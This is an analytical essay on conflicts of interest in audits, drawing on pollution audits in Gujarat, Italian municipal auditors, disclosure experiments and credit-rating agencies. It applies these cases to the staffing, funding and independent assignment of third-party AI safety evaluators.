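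Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which ran the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 50% above it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

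### Which part of the package worked?

The trial shows that the four changes together made auditors more honest. It cannot show what random assignment would have achieved alone, because every plant in the reformed group received all four changes. The researchers say they had too few plants to test each change separately.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit at a plant in the reformed system than at one in the old system. This rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted better auditors. The firms evidently knew how to do an honest audit and did more of them when the incentives changed.

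There is some separate evidence for two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the repeat measurements. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The researchers did not randomise the bonus's timing, so something else could have changed then, but the comparison group showed no such jump. There are also tentative signs that repeat measurements worked without the other changes. Audit firms whose readings the engineers had recently checked became more accurate even at plants that still hired and paid the firms directly, perhaps because the firms realised that the engineers could turn up there too.

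The case for the other two parts rests more on reasoning. Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment would fail if the fee were too low to pay for any measurements, and that a generous fee would fail without inspection, because auditors could keep the money or pass some back to the plant. Inspection would be weak without assignment, since plants would still want to hire lenient auditors. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

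This matters for proposals such as a compulsory audit fund, because a legislature that kept the fund's selection committee but cut its budget for repeat tests would be adopting a scheme that nobody tried in Gujarat.

### Random selection in Italy

Italy later made a simpler change on a much larger scale. Professional auditors review the accounts of Italian municipalities and advise on their budgets, usually for three years at a time. Local politicians used to choose these auditors, but a 2011 law replaced this choice with a public draw from a regional list. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's term ended. The terms ended at different times for reasons unrelated to the reform, so economists could compare municipalities that switched early with those that switched later.

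Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the draw removed most of auditors' local ties. The share of auditors who lived in the municipality they audited fell from 31% to under 1%, the share reappointed for a second term from 57% to 1%, and the share who had the same surname as a local politician from 7% to 1%.

She finds that municipalities with a randomly chosen auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They did so mainly by collecting over 20% more property tax, apparently because they pursued owners who had not been paying. The effect was larger in places with more undeclared buildings.

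Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors’ Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found nearly the opposite. In their data, reported surpluses fell after the reform, and municipalities failed more of the official tests of financial health. They interpret this as good news because they think auditors who no longer depended on local politicians stopped helping those politicians hide bad finances.

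To support this reading, they used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. About 30% of such numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9, so accounts that depart far from this pattern may contain invented figures. After the reform, accounts in central and southern Italy moved closer to the pattern, but accounts across the country as a whole did not.

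The two studies used different methods and somewhat different measures of the surplus. Barone and colleagues included regions with special autonomy in their comparison group, whereas Vannutelli left them out because they set their own fiscal rules. She also compared newly switched municipalities only with those that had not yet switched. Her estimate of the surplus is probably more reliable for these reasons, but neither study had independent measurements like those from Gujarat's engineers, so it is hard to tell whether an auditor changed a municipality's finances or only its accounts.

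A disclosure form cannot remove an auditor's hope of being reappointed. Before the reform Vannutelli studied, first-term auditors could hope for reappointment, while second-term auditors had less to gain by pleasing the mayor. The reform had a larger effect where it replaced a first-term auditor, which she considers suggestive evidence that this hope had made auditors lenient. The benefits also came mostly from auditors who lived at least an hour away, which suggests that social ties matter as well as money.

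But independence may not be enough if auditors lack skill. In another version of the abstract, Vannutelli reports that the effects increased with auditors' expertise and suggests a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and using what auditors know. Italy could draw from a list that gained almost 14,000 new auditors after the reform, who had as much general accounting experience as the existing ones. A draw among AI evaluators would have far fewer competent candidates.

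The reform also drew opposition from large municipalities, which in December 2019 persuaded the national government to let them choose the heads of their audit committees again.

### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Governments have used disclosure far more often than random selection. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The usual reasoning is that a reader who knows about a conflict can treat the advice more skeptically.

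Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that readers discount biased advice too little even when a conflict of interest is disclosed, and that advisers may give worse advice once they have disclosed one. An adviser who expects readers to discount her figure can raise it to compensate. She may also feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing.

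Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment with 147 Carnegie Mellon University students. Some were advisers, who examined jars of coins closely. Others were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, received an adviser's written suggestion and guessed the jar's value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when estimators were accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when estimators guessed high, but the estimators were told this in only one of them.

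The six jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers also privately estimated the amount in each jar and could earn money for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how much each adviser exaggerated.

| What advisers were paid for | Did estimators know? | Average suggestion | Average excess over the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
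| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | Over $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration in the advice. Estimators would have had to discount that advice by another $4 to be no worse off than without disclosure.

Another experiment in the dissertation suggests why readers struggle to do this. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students were warned that the person who supplied the suggestion wanted them to answer too high, and others were told that it was random. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

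In later experiments, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) again examined how advice can become more biased when advisers exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect, or feel that disclosure gives them moral license to be biased.

Other researchers have found that disclosure does less harm, or even helps, when advisers get feedback or face penalties and professional norms. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that the laboratory results are mixed, but argue that the experiments favoring disclosure often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying, and that disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in fields such as medicine.

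Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to a coin-jar experiment. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make bias worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But the clients in their experiment needed accurate information, whereas a developer that hires its own evaluator may prefer a lenient one.

These experiments are a serious objection to relying on disclosure alone. Under the rules that evaluators have proposed for AI audits, however, a declaration can lead to recusal. The experiments are much less relevant there, because a shareholder who leaves the audit won't write a report that she could exaggerate. They apply more directly to ties that AEF-1 only requires evaluators to disclose, such as a rival developer's stake in the evaluating organisation.

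An audit report should also describe its evidence, which a regulator or a second evaluator can check. The students in the jar experiment were given only a number on a slip of paper and had ten seconds to look at the jar, so they could not check the number in the same way. An ordinary reader of a published summary is closer to the students' position.

### Bias in people who mean well

The evidence so far mostly concerns people who knowingly misreported. An evaluator can also be too lenient without realizing it. According to Cain, considerable research suggests that bias from conflicts of interest is more often unintentional than corrupt, although most people think of such conflicts as a problem of corruption. He cites a study in which many patients accepted that gifts might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine that their own doctor was affected.

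The coin-jar experiment weakly suggests the same thing. Advisers who profited from high guesses also made somewhat higher private estimates than the other advisers, even though they could earn money for accuracy. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

There is stronger evidence that figures supplied by others influence professionals' judgments. Cain describes a 1987 experiment in which researchers varied the listing price of a house and asked estate agents to appraise it. Agents are supposed to judge a house by its condition, its location and the prices of similar homes, but the listing price had a large effect on their appraisals even though they had no conflict of interest.

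AI evaluators may face a similar risk when they review a developer's own tests. If a team first reads the developer's conclusion that a model falls short of a danger threshold, that conclusion becomes a starting point, like the listing price. The team could instead write down its own provisional conclusion from the raw results before reading the developer's. This would take little effort, but it would not help an evaluator whose friendships or career hopes had already influenced which results seemed important.

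In 1997, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues treat their trial partly as a test of this idea. The same firms reported far more violations under the new system, so the bias could evidently be reduced. But pollution auditors spend about three days a year at a plant and mostly write down numbers. An evaluator who works beside a developer's staff for four months has more time to adopt their point of view and makes more judgements that it could influence.

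### Rating agencies and accountants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the bundles of loans they sold to investors. Scholl writes that if an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank would go to a more compliant agency. Many bundles with top ratings turned out to be far riskier than their ratings implied.

The crash alone does not prove that the fees caused the bad ratings, because agencies could have made honest mistakes about house prices. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues summarise give better evidence about the cause. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex loan bundles more accurately than the team that handled new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. A general lack of expertise at the agency cannot easily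 explain this gap.

Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is consistent with fees influencing ratings, although the agencies may also have differed in their methods and information.

In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to take payment upfront. An agency no longer lost its fee by giving a low rating, but a disappointed bank could still take its next bundle of loans to another agency.

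American accounting reforms also left the choice of auditor with the client. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often from the same companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after scandals at Enron and other companies, restricted this consulting and created the oversight board, which can inspect and fine auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

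Limits on consulting reduce how much an auditor can lose by being honest. In the earlier example, an evaluator earned $1 million a year from a developer and lost $400,000 in expected fees by writing a damning report. If it also had a $1.5 million consulting contract with the same chance of renewal, the report would reduce its expected income by $1 million. A ban on consulting would bring the expected loss back down to $400,000, which is much smaller but still a strong reason to be lenient.

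It is harder to say how much each part of the Act improved audits, because Congress introduced inspections, penalties and limits on consulting at the same time, just after the scandals had frightened auditors. Counts of errors that come to light later are also ambiguous, as in Italy, because more reported errors could mean worse accounts or more honest auditors. The effect of the repeat measurements in Gujarat is clearer evidence that inspection works, though it comes from a different kind of audit.

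Regulators can also separate the choice of auditor from the payment. Kalkar and colleagues describe a British rule that lets the Financial Conduct Authority require an outside review of a financial firm. Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. A reviewer appointed by the authority has less reason to please the firm, even without a central fund.

### When clients' money does less harm

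An auditor with a reputation for accuracy may be able to charge more, because its clean reports are more convincing. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence of this even in Gujarat, in a companion paper on audit prices. They also think reputation should work better in markets with a few large audit firms. Such firms have more to lose, although the American scandals showed that this was not enough by itself.

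An evaluator's good reputation helps the public only if it is for accuracy and among people who want the truth. METR is funded by donations, so it has reason to want the respect of other safety researchers. An evaluator that sells most of its services to developers might care more about what developers think of it.

Penalties can also discourage false reports if someone enforces them. Gujarat's rules threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their certificates, but the regulator barely read the reports because it assumed they were false. Auditors therefore had little reason to fear filing more false reports. According to Scholl, rating agencies were penalized about a decade late and never heavily enough to threaten their survival. An evaluator of AI systems could likewise collect fees for years before an accident exposed a bad audit.

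Independent selection also has less effect where auditors are already fairly independent. In Italy, the reform had its largest effects in municipalities where the previous auditor was a local resident, the finances were poor or investigators had found more corruption. Vannutelli treats all three as signs that politicians may have captured their auditors. If most of today's AI evaluators are candid, a new selection system might not change their reports much. It would still matter for the evaluators that developers hire next, especially if the work becomes compulsory and profitable.

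### From pollutants to AI systems

The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. Parts of an AI audit allow similar checks. If an evaluator reports how often a set of attacks gets past a model's safeguards, a second team can run the same attacks on the same version of the model. The developer would have to keep a copy of that version, because it might replace the model or change its safeguards within days.

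Chance makes even this comparison less exact. Suppose an attack truly succeeds 5% of the time. In 100 attempts, it will usually succeed between 1 and 9 times, so one honest team could report 1% and another 9%. With 1,000 attempts, the usual range narrows to about 3.7% to 6.3%. An inspector should therefore expect some disagreement and look for evaluators whose errors consistently favour the developer.

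A lenient evaluator can also pass this check by leaving out its best attack. Every number in its report would be correct, so the second team would reproduce them all. To catch the omission, the second team would have to invent its own attacks, which takes far more work than repeating a measurement and gives a less certain answer. If it found a weakness the first team didn't report, the first team might have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky. Without common standards, experts may also disagree about whether the new attack reflects a real danger.

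Gujarat's accuracy bonus would suit only simple measurements that a second team can repeat. For judgements that can't be checked this way, it would reward agreement, as peer prediction does.

AI auditors need enough time and access to do the work, as well as an adequate fee. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI initially gave evaluators only two days on site. A fund that did the same, even if it chose evaluators independently, could repeat the mistake of paying 24,000 rupees for a 40,000-rupee audit.

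More honest reports may not make AI systems safer by themselves. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution under a regulator that was already willing to cut off their electricity. A developer that faces no penalty for a bad report has less reason to respond, although publicity, lawsuits or worried customers might put some pressure on it.

A government could test independent selection of AI auditors by introducing it for some companies before others, in random order, and having a second team repeat a sample of audits under both systems. This would avoid the ambiguity of the Italian results. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and even Gujarat's 473 plants were too few to separate the effects of four changes. A useful trial would probably have to include the many businesses that use AI in areas such as hiring or teaching, where audits are more numerous and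 the harms are easier to count.

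## Are there enough evaluators for strict conflict rules?

Recusal, cooling-off periods and rotation all reduce the number of people who may carry out an audit. Whether such rules are practical for AI auditing depends on how many evaluators there are and how many of them have ties to the companies they would audit.

### How large the pool is

There seems to be no published headcount of AI safety evaluators, but figures for individual organisations suggest the field is small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that METR had 20 staff at some point after it became a separate organisation in December 2023. Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026, but it mainly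 tests how well models do industry-specific tasks. Kevin Werbach, who runs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

Funding has grown faster than staff. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round the same month. But money can't quickly produce experienced evaluators, because most expertise in frontier AI safety is still at the developers, as a Fortune commentary (2026) points out.

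Embedded assessments require many staff. Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. That is more than 12% of METR's staff for one developer. Teams of six at all six companies that signed the White House accord would require 36 people. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment of at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. With a separate team for each area, the six companies would need 108 people, more than twice METR's staff.

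One team could cover two areas, and some of these companies may need less scrutiny than others. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that lawmakers require verification only for systems risky enough to need it. But demand for evaluators will grow as laws such as Illinois's make regular audits compulsory.

### How many evaluators have ties

Nobody appears to have counted how many evaluators own shares in a developer or used to work for one. Bak-Coleman writes that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members are staffed by former employees of AI companies, effective altruist charities and groups funded by those charities. He says his map of these connections is not exhaustive, and it does not give the share of evaluators with each kind of tie. Cultural and social ties would be even harder to count.

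A rule that excluded every former employee of an AI developer would exclude critics along with loyalists. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022. She told Time that she had been one of its most openly critical employees and wanted a neutral organisation to develop evaluations. Shares are a clearer problem, but Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell, so a strict test on shareholding would exclude some of them for a while even if they wanted to sell.

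Donations create ties for whole organisations. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the organisation's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donors attached no restrictions, and the policy rules out funding that gives a donor editorial control. A rule that treated these donations as disqualifying would bar Transluce from auditing either company.

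A conflict rule can exclude far more evaluators if it applies to organisations rather than individuals. Suppose 10% of evaluators have a tie to a particular developer, and the ties are spread at random. A rule that excludes only those people removes 10% of the pool. If one person's tie disqualified their whole organisation, an organisation with 20 evaluators would have an 88% chance of being disqualified.

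### Enough candidates for each audit, but too few for both

Conflicts can make a set of audits impossible to staff even when each audit seems to have plenty of candidates. Suppose two developers each need an audit by three people, and nobody has time for both. A strict rule excludes anyone who has ever worked or consulted for the developer in question:

| Evaluator | Past tie | First audit | Second audit |
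|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second developer | Eligible | Excluded |
| 2, 3 and 4 | None | Eligible | Eligible |
| 5 | First developer | Excluded | Eligible |
| 6 | Both developers | Excluded | Excluded |

Each audit has four eligible evaluators for three places. But evaluators 2, 3 and 4 are eligible for both, so the two audits together have only five eligible people for six places.

Hall's theorem, which the mathematician Philip Hall proved in 1935, gives the general condition. Take any set S of places, and let N(S) be the set of evaluators who are eligible for at least one of them. If each evaluator can fill one place, an assigner can fill every place exactly when

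|N(S)| ≥ |S| for every set S,

where the bars mean the number of members. In words, every group of places must have at least as many eligible evaluators as places. Here each audit passes the test alone (4 ≥ 3), but the two together fail it (5 < 6).

The assigner could fix this by applying the strict rule only to the person who leads each audit. Everyone else would disclose past jobs and contracts but could still take part. Evaluator 1 could then lead the first audit with 2 and 3, and evaluator 4 could lead the second with 5 and 6. Hall's condition would then hold. The two lead positions have five candidates between them, and any group that includes a supporting position has all six evaluators for at most six positions.

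This works because the ties in the example are old jobs and contracts. If evaluator 6 owned shares in both developers, AEF-1 would still require recusal, and the assigner would again be one person short. The assigner could ask one evaluator to do both audits in turn, but the second developer would have to wait, and that evaluator would learn both rivals' secrets.

Poor coordination can create a shortage even when there are enough evaluators. Suppose the second audit needs only two people, so there are five places for five eligible evaluators. If the first developer books evaluators 2, 3 and 4 before anyone else is hiring, only evaluator 5 is left for the second audit, because the strict rule excludes evaluator 1. Someone planning both audits together would have assigned 1, 2 and 3 to the first and 4 and 5 to the second. This is a reason, in addition to independence, to have a central committee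 assign evaluators.

Shortages are most likely in narrow subjects. Suppose three organisations can audit the monitoring of AI agents, and each has a 50% chance of a disqualifying tie to any given developer. If the ties are independent, one audit in eight has no eligible organisation, and half have fewer than two. Shared donors and former employers would make the ties overlap. If all three always had conflicts with the same developers, half of the audits would have no eligible organisation.

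### Which assignment methods work with few candidates

Capped random assignment limits each evaluator's chance of getting a particular audit, so it needs a minimum number of eligible evaluators. Their chances must add up to the number of places on the audit. If no evaluator's chance can exceed q, the audit needs at least 1/q eligible evaluators per place. With a cap of 0.5, an audit with one place needs at least two eligible evaluators, and an audit with three places needs at least six.

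A conference with thousands of reviewers easily meets this requirement. In the two-audit example, though, the strict rule leaves four candidates for three places, so at least one of them must have at least a 75% chance of being assigned. Relaxing the rule for supporting staff makes a cap of 0.5 just possible, because the assigner can split all six evaluators at random into two groups of three, and every such split gives each audit at least one person who can lead it. If only one evaluator understands a subject, the assigner must either accept someone less skilled or raise the cap to 1, which guarantees the specialist the audit even if they are dishonest.

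Partitioning, in which evaluators judge only applicants from another group, shrinks a small pool further. If twelve organisations apply for licences and the agency splits them in half, each applicant has six possible judges instead of eleven. If conflicts rule out half of those, three remain on average, and a specialist applicant may have none who understand its work. When only two of the twelve know a subject, a random split puts them in the same half 45% of the time, and then neither can judge the other. The agency could deliberately separate them, unless they share a funder or board member and its rules require it to keep linked organisations in the same half.

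Statistical models of bidding and tests for collusion need far more data than a dozen organisations can supply. Proficiency tests and inspections of finished audits work even with a single candidate, provided the agency can find someone else to write the test or do the inspection. Rules based on match scores also work in small pools if someone other than the candidates sets the scores. In a very small field, the assigner therefore has to rely more on checking each evaluator and less on chance or competition between evaluators.

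### How AI audits differ from conferences

Conference methods also depend on conditions other than the number of participants:

| Feature | Scientific conference | AI safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Often thousands of reviewers | A few small organisations, plus some large consulting firms |
| Cost of a bad decision | A weak paper gets in or a good one is rejected | A developer may release or keep using a dangerous system |
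| Pay | Reviewers usually work unpaid | Fees, donations or free access, depending on the evaluator |
| Repeated dealings | Authors usually don't know who reviewed them | The same evaluators return to the same few developers |
| Secrecy | Reviewers see the whole submission | Developers control access and can request redactions |
| Who gets the work | Individual people | An organisation, which then chooses staff |

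The higher stakes are a reason for stricter rules, but they also make it more harmful to turn away the best specialist. If an audit's only evaluator is a poor match for the work, no one else can make up for it, as other reviewers can at a conference.

Pay also differs between evaluators. CNBC reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. Evaluators that take no fees still deal with the same companies repeatedly. METR has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and others for years, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

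Some organisations depend less on invitations. In a comment on the LessWrong post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone writing for Redwood Research says that losing official relationships with developers would be a pity but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence. An organisation with other work and funding can more easily risk offending a developer. An assigner could therefore consider how much of an evaluator's work depends on one company, as well as what shares the evaluator's staff hold.

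Secrecy makes an evaluator's work harder to check and reduces the pool of evaluators. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see where information is missing. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

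Developers can also reject individual staff on security grounds, so the assigner needs more candidates than the audit has places. METR has agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and may have to keep two teams apart to protect each company's secrets. If it does, fewer of the same 50 people will be available for each audit.

Assigning organisations makes some conflicts easier to resolve. If one METR employee has a tie to Anthropic, METR can send someone else, whereas a conference has to find another reviewer. But the assigner has to check the people as well as the organisation, and check again when the staff change. Kalkar and colleagues also expect IVOs to range from established firms to individual consultants, and a consultant with a conflict has no colleague to send instead.

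### Ways to enlarge the pool

The obvious answer is to train more evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A newcomer might first qualify to repeat published tests under supervision, and only later to design attacks or lead an audit. This would free experienced evaluators for harder work, although they would have to spend some time teaching.

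Mixed teams can use people who would not qualify alone. A security specialist who has never studied AI can look for ways to bypass a monitoring system, while a former employee of the developer explains how the system works. Someone without ties to the developer leads the team, but her independence only protects the audit if she has enough skill to notice when the former employee steers the team away from a weak spot.

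Large consulting firms can provide staff faster than small nonprofits can train them. Anthropic has brought in people from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. But these firms may want other work from developers, so hiring them can ease a staff shortage while creating a commercial conflict. Banning firms from selling other services to the companies they audit would reduce this problem, but some might give up auditing to keep the consulting work.

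Governments could pay to train evaluators who do not depend on developers. The think tank interface recommends that the EU's AI Office and member states use grants, competitions and other funding to build a market for assessments, and consider expanding government evaluation institutes. These institutes would still have to compete with developers for specialists.

Evaluators in other regions are less likely to share employers or friends with developers' staff in California, and may know about risks that Californians would miss. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

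*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found a similar division of labour. African teams often supplied data, languages and test designs, while outside institutions controlled the computing power and model access. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control these resources were at most partially independent. Inviting such teams to contribute tasks therefore adds useful knowledge but few organisations that could carry out an audit alone. To audit alone, they would need secure funding, computing power and model access that a developer could not withdraw after a bad report.

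AI tools might let each evaluator examine more evidence. But they were often unreliable in the investigation at OpenAI, and the most capable tool may come from the company under audit.

### Does speed matter more than purity?

Training and new funding will take time, and AI development is moving quickly. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, an expert may return from a two-year cooling-off period to systems that work quite differently from the ones she knew.

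Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers start embedded assessments now and improve them later. METR's first pilot supports this, because the weaknesses METR found might have remained if Anthropic had waited for a large, fully independent profession of evaluators.

But a weak audit can do harm if people rely on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Temporary exceptions can also become permanent, because evaluators and developers who benefit from them will argue for keeping them.

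The trade-off depends on how much a conflict affects what an evaluator reports. Suppose a former employee would find a serious flaw 80% of the time and an outsider would find it 30% of the time. If the outsider reports every flaw he finds, the former employee is the better choice as long as she reports more than 37.5% of the flaws she finds.

Some conflicts are bad enough to fail that test. In Gujarat, auditors whom the plants chose and paid disclosed at most about one in eight violations of the particulate limit, judging by the engineers' readings. There is no comparable figure for evaluators who once worked for a developer. Until there is, relaxing the rules on past jobs makes more sense than relaxing the rules on who chooses and pays the evaluator.

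Under METR's own conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the test for an individual conflict is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR applies the test to its own staff, but a designating body could apply it whenever an audit has too few candidates without ties. The body would first have to search for an evaluator without the tie, then publish the reason for the exception and set a date for it to end. Repeated exceptions for the same kind of audit would show the body where to spend money on training.
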